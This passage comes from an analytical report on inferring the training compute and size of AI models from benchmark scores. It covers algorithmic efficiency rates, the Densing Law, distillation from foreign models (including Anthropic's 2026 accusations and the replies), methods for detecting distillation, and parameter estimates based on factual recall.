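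The exact multipliers are uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Still, it explains how a single invention can look like steady progress. If developers use more compute every year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows every year, even if nobody invents anything else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* develops this point.

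The measured rate therefore depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that Transformers with a mixture of experts improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but have a constant advantage of about 2x over ordinary Transformers. The reference models in a compute estimate are Transformers, so the curve already includes much of the historical gain. An analyst who corrects that curve with a rate measured from LSTMs may subtract the same progress twice.

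Better data is the other likely source of the gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with changes in training text over a similar period. It found that better data had contributed more, but calls it naive to conclude that work on models mattered little. An open-weight release reveals a model's design but usually not its training text, so outsiders can count the experts in a Chinese model and still miss much of what makes it efficient.

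### Correcting an estimate for time

Suppose that one developer's model is the first to reach a certain score, and another developer reaches it t months later. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, then

later compute = first compute / r^(t/12)

With r = 3 and t = 8, the divisor is 3^(8/12), or 2.1. If the first model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the later one needed about 9.6 × 10²⁴. Eight months is the lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The table gives the divisor for both lags.

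| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Divisor after 4 months | Divisor after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | Small-scale experiments, extrapolated (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3x | Text prediction, 2012–2023 (the 2024 study) | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 6x | Benchmark scores of leading models (*Rosetta Stone*) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10x | Anson Ho's best guess | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 16x | Catching up with existing scores, median (MIRI) | 2.5 | 6.3 |
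| 60x | The same, weighted average (MIRI) | 3.9 | 15 |

For an 8-month lag, the slowest and fastest rates give results that differ by a factor of nine. The length of the lag also matters. Four months at 10x a year gives about the same correction as eight months at 3x a year.

MIRI's rates fit this calculation best in principle, because they describe how fast the compute needed to match an old score falls. But they include the effects of distillation and benchmark tuning, so an analyst who adjusts for those separately would count them twice. Without those effects, a range of 3x to 10x a year seems defensible, which makes the correction for eight months between 2.1x and 4.6x.

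Efficiency also improves unevenly. Ho and another Epoch AI researcher, Arden Berg, estimated that early reasoning models improved on GPQA and on MATH, a set of competition problems, by as much as if they had used about 10x the training compute. If a developer adopted reasoning during the eight months in question, an average annual rate could badly understate its gain on such tests.

### The Densing Law

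A much-quoted claim is that the capability of language models per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. The original version is by Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. They define a model's density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would need to do as well on the same tests. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a model with 2 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out about four months after Mistral-7B and matched it with 35% of the parameters.

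If density doubles every 3.5 months, it rises nearly 11x a year, but training compute doesn't fall at that rate. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, and developers have made small models better by training them on far more text. If a developer halves the parameters and doubles the tokens, density can double while training compute stays the same.

Meta's models show how large this effect can be. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-70B, which it had trained on 2 trillion tokens with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Nine months later came Llama 3-8B, with about a ninth of the parameters. In Epoch AI's tests the smaller model scored 30% on GPQA Diamond and the larger one 25%. Meta had used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3-8B, so its training compute was 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, only 11% less. (Both scores are close to chance, so they give little evidence that the smaller model was better.)

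Higher density does let a model run on less compute, since each token passes through fewer parameters, so it matters more for the serving fleet than for training compute. The Densing Law also tracks the densest models, and Xiao and colleagues note that the rate varies with the benchmarks and the reference model. It doesn't hold for every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models on factual recall. The law predicted that accuracy at a given size would rise by 1.29 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

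### Has scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient?

The corrections above assume that a developer is about as efficient as its competitors at the same date. Some argue that export controls have forced Chinese laboratories to be more efficient than their competitors. These laboratories have published many techniques for saving compute, but the techniques reduce different quantities.

A mixture of experts reduces the FLOP per token. DeepSeek's first large model, from January 2024, used all of its 67 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V2, released four months later, used only 21 billion parameters per token, so DeepSeek could train it on four times as many tokens with only 1.3 times the compute. The GPQA score rose from 21% to 42%, though more text and other changes also contributed.

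Low-precision training lets each chip perform more operations per second, but doesn't change the number of operations or the capability gained per FLOP. It helps a laboratory that is short of chips, and it can mislead an analyst who estimates compute from the hardware. More efficient forms of attention mainly save memory and computation on long texts. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data the model stores about earlier tokens, which is especially useful in serving.

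An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts the parameters. A better one, such as Muon, can reduce training compute because the model needs fewer steps to reach the same quality. Much of the public evidence on such changes comes from small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, competitors race to train a model with at most 124 million active parameters to a fixed standard on eight H100s. Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that this contest misses effects that depend on scale. The contest also measures time, so a change that speeds up training counts as an improvement even if it saves no FLOP.

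Developers also publish their own gains, such as Moonshot's claim of 2.5x for Kimi K3. A gain over a laboratory's previous method doesn't show that the laboratory is ahead of its competitors, who may have made the same improvement without announcing it. Outsiders also can't simply multiply the published gains together, because improvements overlapped so much in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

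A more direct test is to compare models released at about the same time. The table uses Epoch AI's records for March to July 2024 and the slope of 12 GPQA points per tenfold increase in compute. Efficiency is relative to Llama 3-70B:

relative efficiency = (7.9 × 10²⁴ / training compute) × 10^((score − 38) / 12)

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score | Relative efficiency |
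|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | China | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 17x |
| Llama 3.1-70B (Meta) | United States | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 3.8x |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | United States, United Kingdom | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 2.1x |
| Llama 3-70B (Meta) | United States | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 1x |
| DBRX (Databricks) | United States | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 0.7x |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI, now Z.ai) | China | about 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 36% | 0.4x |

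Measurement noise could account for the whole difference between the two Llama models, but not for DeepSeek-V2's lead. Even at the unfavorable end of a 90% interval for noise, DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times as efficient as Llama 3-70B. GLM-4, the other Chinese model, ranks last, but its rank is unreliable because its compute figure depends on an unsourced guess of 200 billion parameters and could be off by a factor of ten. The comparison supports a claim about DeepSeek in 2024 but provides almost no evidence about Chinese laboratories as a group.

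Later evidence also favors DeepSeek. Its V3.2-Exp model, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than any other model in MIRI's data that had reached the same score. But the data left out several leading closed models because they had no usable compute estimates. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's earlier o1 at ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and added little compute afterward.

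Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons why having less compute could help or hinder a laboratory in finding better algorithms. A laboratory with little compute has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while one with an enormous training run has more to lose and may prefer proven methods. But laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and test whether an idea still works at scale. They also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

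In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team supports the second position. The team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Publication also makes a lasting Chinese lead less likely, because American laboratories can adopt whatever DeepSeek describes. Epoch AI concludes that laboratories short of compute probably do not innovate faster than competitors with more.

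That seems the better-supported view of who makes discoveries, but it does not establish how efficient each laboratory's released models are. The American models with known training compute are mostly open-weight ones from companies such as Meta, so an analyst who uses them as a reference set may be comparing a Chinese laboratory with relatively inefficient competitors.

Such a reference set would overstate a more efficient laboratory's compute by exactly its efficiency advantage. With Llama 3-70B as the reference, DeepSeek-V2's 42% implies 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times what DeepSeek used. An official who trusted that figure might look for smuggled chips that do not exist. But an official who assumed that every Chinese laboratory had a large efficiency advantage might attribute high scores to efficiency when a laboratory had in fact obtained more chips.

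An analyst can avoid using a national average by starting from the laboratory's own earlier models. DeepSeek-V3's training compute is known, so the analyst can compare a later DeepSeek model with it on the same tests and correct for algorithmic progress between the two. This accounts for any advantage DeepSeek already had when it trained V3. How much its methods have improved since then is uncertain, and the uncertainty is large when the models are a year or more apart. If efficiency improves by 3x to 10x a year, the gain over two years is between 9x and 100x.

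## How far does training on a foreign model's outputs distort the estimate?

A laboratory can also raise its scores through distillation, by training its model (the "student") on text generated by another company's stronger model (the "teacher"). An estimate based on benchmarks attributes the student's whole score to its developer's training compute, even though the score also depends on the compute the other company used to train the teacher.

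### Probabilities, answers and transcripts

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the form of distillation that Google researchers developed in 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. A teacher might give "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 6% and all other tokens 4% together. A student that trains on these numbers also learns which alternatives are plausible. Someone who queries the teacher through an API normally receives only the selected token, probably "Paris". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, because APIs don't expose what the original technique needs (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects).

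Final answers are the simplest such data. Reasoning traces are more useful because they also contain the intermediate steps, and many American developers hide the traces for that reason. Agent transcripts record a whole attempt at a task, including the model's commands, their results and its corrections.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two further uses of a teacher model in which the student never imitates the teacher's text. A developer can have the teacher clean its training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so the amount of text a developer collected is a poor guide to how much it gained.

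### Who pays for the teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the cost of distillation into three parts. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, their formula becomes

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the active parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher was trained on. The three terms are, in order, the compute used to train the student, to generate the student's data with the teacher, and to train the teacher. A developer that uses a foreign teacher through an API needs its own chips only to train the student.

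Suppose that a teacher has 100 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese laboratory collects 200 billion tokens from it and trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them. That takes 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.3% of V3's training compute. If the student's score then rises as much as it would have with three times the training compute, a benchmark estimate will be three times too high:

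estimated compute = actual compute × s

The saving from distillation, s, is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase its own training compute to get the same score without the teacher. If s = 3, an analyst would estimate about 10²⁵ FLOP when the developer had used 3.3 × 10²⁴.

American developers also distill models. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, so a benchmark estimate would overstate the training compute of a Flash model as well. But Google also trained the larger models, so the error is less misleading about the company's resources. When the teacher is a foreign model, the estimate includes computation that the laboratory never ran on its own chips.

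The bias also depends on the reference models' training data. If their developers used synthetic data from stronger models, the fitted curve already includes part of the gain from such data, and only the student's additional benefit distorts the estimate.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. The students had access to the teachers' probabilities. When the comparison left out the compute used to train the teacher, distillation beat ordinary training at the same student compute, up to a threshold amount of compute that rose with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training did better. When the comparison included the teacher's training compute, ordinary training always did better. Distillation therefore saves compute only if someone else has trained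 the teacher or the developer uses it for many purposes.

Once the teacher improved past a certain point, the student could no longer imitate it well, and the student's own performance fell.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. Student models needed less data when they learned from a teacher model, but in two of three configurations the total computation, including the teacher's runs, was higher. If a developer buys the teacher's outputs through an API, those runs would not show up in any estimate of the developer's chips.

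### Anthropic's accusation and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The laboratories mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which can supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

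Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on what other companies had observed. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Such records are good evidence of who sent the requests, though outsiders can't check them. They are weaker evidence of what the laboratories did with the answers. A laboratory might discard most of the answers or use them only to evaluate its own models.

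The three firms did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Reuters reporter Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a skeptical reaction online, where many people pointed to Anthropic's own disputes over training data. That criticism concerns fairness and is not evidence about whether the exchanges took place.

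Moonshot has denied using distillation to build its later Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, attributed the model's gains to original changes in architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3, an employee replied that Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days before K3's launch (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That short interval is a good argument against Fable 5 having been an important teacher, but it doesn't rule out earlier Claude models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said distillation was common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

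On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But 李 had reported in July that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Both claims may be true, since a lab can distill on a large scale and still owe most of its results to other work.

### Sixteen million exchanges in tokens

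Anthropic did not give the length of the exchanges. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, or roughly 150 to 400 billion in total. The table applies his range to each laboratory and adds a lower estimate of 1,000 tokens per exchange, about the length of an ordinary question and answer.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Highest figure relative to DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens |
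|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 0.03% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion | 0.6% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion | 2.2% |

Even MiniMax's highest figure is less than 1% of LongCat 2.0's 35 trillion tokens. The higher figures may count some text more than once, because an agent often resends the whole history of its task with each new request. But Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, so it may have missed some.

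The exchanges saved the laboratories little chip time. An eight-chip machine in DeepSeek's fleet produces 14,800 tokens per second, so writing 325 billion tokens would take about 49,000 chip-hours, under 2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, which fits projects that generate far more text than they keep. His institute used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data for its open model Olmo 3. Claude's outputs must have been useful to MiniMax mostly for their quality.

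The extracted quantities look much larger next to the datasets used in post-training. Olmo 3's set for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers, had 20 billion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion for DeepSeek-R1's set and argues that the extracted tokens would exceed it by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three laboratories. But the division was very uneven. On Lambert's assumptions, MiniMax's exchanges contain 20 to 50 times as many tokens as R1's set, while DeepSeek's contain fewer than that set. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model.

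A small set of distilled examples can matter because the student model already has most of its knowledge from pretraining, and the examples mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, researchers trained a model on fewer than 920 distilled examples. It reasoned notably better than the same model without them, and better than versions trained with reinforcement learning alone.

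Examples can also make later reinforcement learning more productive. Suppose a model tries each problem 16 times and learns only when at least one attempt succeeds. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will learn from 0.16% of the problems, but if imitation raises its success rate to one in ten, it will learn from 81%. A few thousand good transcripts could therefore save much computation in a domain where the model would otherwise almost always fail.

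### Experiments on large models

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI compiled the results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on the MATH and GPQA Diamond benchmarks.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
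| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA Diamond, it scored only 9 points above guessing, while R1 scored 46 points above. Epoch AI estimated that reaching the distilled models' scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute for GPQA and several orders of magnitude more for MATH. By that estimate, an analyst who inferred these models' compute from mathematics scores alone would overestimate it by several orders of magnitude.

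Across broader sets of tests, the savings look smaller. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and therefore about a sixth of the training compute. Epoch AI treats 6x as an upper bound on the gain from distillation, because Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements. Epoch AI's overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten.

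Results on agent tasks are mixed. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 37 successful transcripts from a stronger teacher. On 44 tasks of an unfamiliar kind, the teacher solved 20, while the student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another. On a separate set of 18 hard tasks, the student did best with its reasoning limited to 1,500 characters, solving 44%, compared with 17% at a limit of 3,000 characters and 6% with no reasoning. These samples are small, but they suggest that a student can't simply adopt a stronger model's long reasoning.

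*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a different method, in which the student consults a teacher it can reach only through text and then learns from its own attempts at the task. A 9-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 30.3 on a test of agent skills it had not trained on, against 30.6 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence of saved compute than the difference in size implies, because only about 3 billion of the larger model's parameters are active for each token (the "A3B" in its name), so it may well need less arithmetic per token than the student. More usefully, a student that only imitated the teacher's responses scored 4.4 points lower on the main test.

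### How much of Chinese progress?

Published judgments of distillation's importance range from "essential" to "oversold". Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* considers it essential, based on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Such papers show that many researchers work on distillation, but they can't show how much it contributed to any commercial model.

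CNAS also thinks the contribution is large. It argues that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would not run such campaigns if they brought no benefit, and that China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped. The first argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the contribution is large, because API access costs so little compared with training a leading model that even a modest benefit would justify it.

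Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that people have oversold the effect of distillation. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills. In his view, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without this starting data, though less efficiently. He expects that Chinese laboratories could pay domestic experts to write examples if American companies cut off access.

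That is a good reason to doubt that Chinese progress would stop without distillation, but it is less reassuring for someone estimating compute. The less efficient route would have taken more computation, and s measures that extra computation. Examples from human experts would also raise a score without increasing FLOP.

Lambert takes a similar position to Beren's in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a new domain, and that it has become less important as developers have expanded reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and an open-weight model may be easier to learn from than Claude or GPT. He doubts laboratories can afford to use the most expensive models as graders during reinforcement learning. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* complicates this argument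 a little, because a teacher helped a student learn from its own attempts, though only with small models.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models and gain from it. She thought distillation was probably not the main reason they keep up, and that several other factors were at least as important.

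Nobody outside the laboratories can measure this distortion by experiment. As CNAS explains, the experiment would require two training runs that were identical except for the distilled data and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and analysts have neither the laboratories' models nor their data.

The benefit probably also differs between laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distill because they lack good data, whereas those inside large technology groups can use data from other parts of the business. A single correction for all Chinese models would therefore be a mistake. For a laboratory that distilled as heavily as MiniMax allegedly did, dividing a benchmark estimate by anything from 1 to about 5 seems defensible. For DeepSeek, the exchanges Anthropic reported give little reason to divide by much more than 1.

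### Can outsiders detect distillation?

Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert thinks this happens when a laboratory trains on Claude's reasoning traces, because a model learning to predict text also picks up its recurring phrases. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, uses such slips about identity as one of two ways to measure distillation. But the public internet contains many chatbot transcripts, so a model could pick up the name even if its developer never queried Claude. A slip shows that the training data included text from or about the other model, but it gives little evidence of how much there was or who collected it.

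Style provides similar evidence. Analysts group models by the words and phrases they overuse. According to Epoch AI, one such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this deserves, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on text from DeepSeek's. A resemblance can't show which model was trained on the other's outputs, and it may arise because both were trained on a third model's.

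*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) sets out a more careful comparison, testing whether a judge can tell the teacher's answers from the student's both before and after distillation. Outsiders seldom have the pre-distillation version of a commercial model, and without it, it is hard to tell how much of a resemblance comes from distillation.

Shared mistakes can be stronger evidence of distillation than shared style. Two models may give the same correct answer because it is true, but there are fewer other explanations for both inventing the same wrong date for an obscure event. If one in 1,000 unrelated models would make a particular mistake, and one in ten students would, each match multiplies the odds of distillation by 100. This holds only if the mistakes are independent, since one faulty web page in both training sets could produce dozens of matches.

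Some newer tests are accurate in the laboratory. The method in *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains a small mixture-of-experts model to imitate each suspect, then compares which experts the imitations use. It correctly identified every student of DeepSeek-R1 in a test without access to either model's parameters. But the students were small, and a commercial model that learned from many sources would probably be much harder to classify.

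A teacher model's developer can make its students easier to detect by adding a watermark, a slight statistical bias in token choice that depends on a secret key. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 1,200 student models trained on a watermarked teacher's outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its method detected 79% of them in one watermark setting and 45% in another, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier method. A positive result is strong evidence that the student learned from that particular teacher. But the test requires the key, and it would miss a laboratory that used the teacher only to grade answers or clean data.

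Uneven benchmark results are weaker evidence of distillation. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this if programming skill is easier to extract, but so could a decision to focus on commercially useful skills. The gaps CAISI found between public and private tests are just as ambiguous, because distillation, tuning or a real lack of skill could cause them.

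## Can a closed model's size be estimated from the facts it knows?

Better algorithms and distillation can raise a model's reasoning scores without adding parameters. Recall of obscure facts is harder to improve that way. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store the year a small town in Maine was founded, and each parameter can hold only a little information.

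In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a model with 55 million parameters could memorize one million facts, and one with 160 million could memorize seven million. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used artificial facts to measure the limit and arrived at 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models, using random data in which there was nothing to learn except the data itself. These figures give a lower limit on size:

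minimum parameters = facts stored × bits per fact / bits per parameter

If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes 9 bits, or between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. But nobody can list every fact a model has stored, and the facts in a test indicate almost nothing about its size by themselves. Storing 1,400 such years, for example, would take only about 6,300 parameters. Analysts therefore compare the model's recall with that of models whose size is known.

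### Seven tiers of obscurity

Bojie Li of Pine AI made this comparison in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which he released in April 2026 and later revised. His test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li assigned the questions to tiers using six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that all six got wrong. A model has to name the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year Eliot, Maine, was founded in the fifth, and the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada) in the seventh.

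After removing 89 faulty questions, Li averaged each model's accuracy over the tiers and fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

recall = 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions) + 0.242

Qwen3.7 Max, a closed model from Alibaba, scored 71.0%. Solving for size gives about 880 billion parameters (887 billion with unrounded coefficients). A change of one percentage point in recall changes this estimate by 16%.

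The line accounts for 91% of the variation in recall (R² = 0.910). When Li held out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Reasoning tests indicate size much less reliably. On 30 open models with published GPQA Diamond scores, size accounted for 52% of the variation in those scores and 90% of the variation in recall.

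For mixture-of-experts models, recall follows total parameters (R² = 0.67) more closely than active parameters (0.41), which makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC examined the first version of the paper in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). They point out that most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, a range too narrow to allow a high R². The typical error was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

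Li does not correct for release date because recall at a given size, unlike the abilities covered by the Densing Law, shows no significant trend over time. A small trend is still possible. A trend at the upper end of the 95% interval, 0.33 points a month, would make a model look about 1.8x larger than one of the same size released a year earlier.

### Guesses and refusals

The first version of the paper estimated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Sturb and LawrenceC showed that this raised small models' scores most, because they guess often and would have scored below zero on the hard tiers. This flattened the line relating score to size, so the same high score corresponded to a larger model. After removing the floor at zero and 131 questions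 they considered ambiguous or wrong, they estimated 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates this high are extrapolations, because the calibration has only two reference points at or above a trillion.

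The fit to open models can't show which scoring rule is right. Li tried penalties from zero to two points per wrong answer, and R² stayed between 0.91 and 0.94. Over the same range, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. Claude models often decline to answer when unsure, whereas GPT-4.1 almost always guesses.

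Without a penalty, a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions, and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Overall recall fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, which on Li's line would mean the newer model was 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

The 3.2x interval is also too narrow for some models, because Li calibrated it without open models that refused excessively or had lost recall in post-training. An outsider can count a closed model's refusals but can't tell how much recall it has lost. The error can be large. Without reasoning, the method estimated DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 1.5 trillion, and V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, at 181 billion. Flash therefore appeared to be eight times the size of Pro. With reasoning, the estimate for Pro was 2.2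 trillion.

### Completing lines from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests recall of well-known texts instead of asking factual questions. The model receives between 4 and 24 words from one of 37 texts, such as *Hamlet* or the US Constitution, and has to supply the next word. Nearly every developer's training data contains these texts many times, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. The method also measures accuracy on four obscure texts, to separate memory from general skill at predicting words.

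This produces 444 numbers per model. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, reduces them to one index z, the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Nikolić fitted the index to 19 dense open-weight models:

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When each model was held out in turn, every estimate was within 2x of the true size. For closed models, which may be mixtures of experts, Nikolić halves the estimate and treats the result as a lower bound. He gets a second lower bound by comparing the closed model with each dense model text by text. If the closed model is better than a dense model by more than chance would explain, it is presumably larger. He uses the higher of the two bounds as the final figure.

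On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound was always below the true size, at between 11% and 86% of it. Sixteen successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 17%. The text-by-text comparison can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, because the largest dense models in the set, two versions of Hermes, are that size. Li's test put those two at only 22 and 58 billion, so fine-tuning may have damaged their recall and made them easier to outscore. Fine-tuning seems to have affected their recall of famous texts less, since Nikolić's own estimates for them were within a factor of two of their true size.

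### Where the two methods disagree

Nikolić gives bounds for 21 closed models, many of which Li also tested. The table uses Li's scores with reasoning turned off, because Nikolić tested the models that way. Where Li published no size estimate for that setting, the figure comes from his fitted line.

| Model | Recall in Li's test | Size from Li's line (90% range) | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
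| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion (677 billion–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion (394 billion–4.0 trillion) | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion (334 billion–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 766 billion (240 billion–2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.1% | 499 billion (156 billion–1.6 trillion) | 12 billion |
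| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 49 billion (15–157 billion) | 405 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 28 billion (9–88 billion) | 49 billion |

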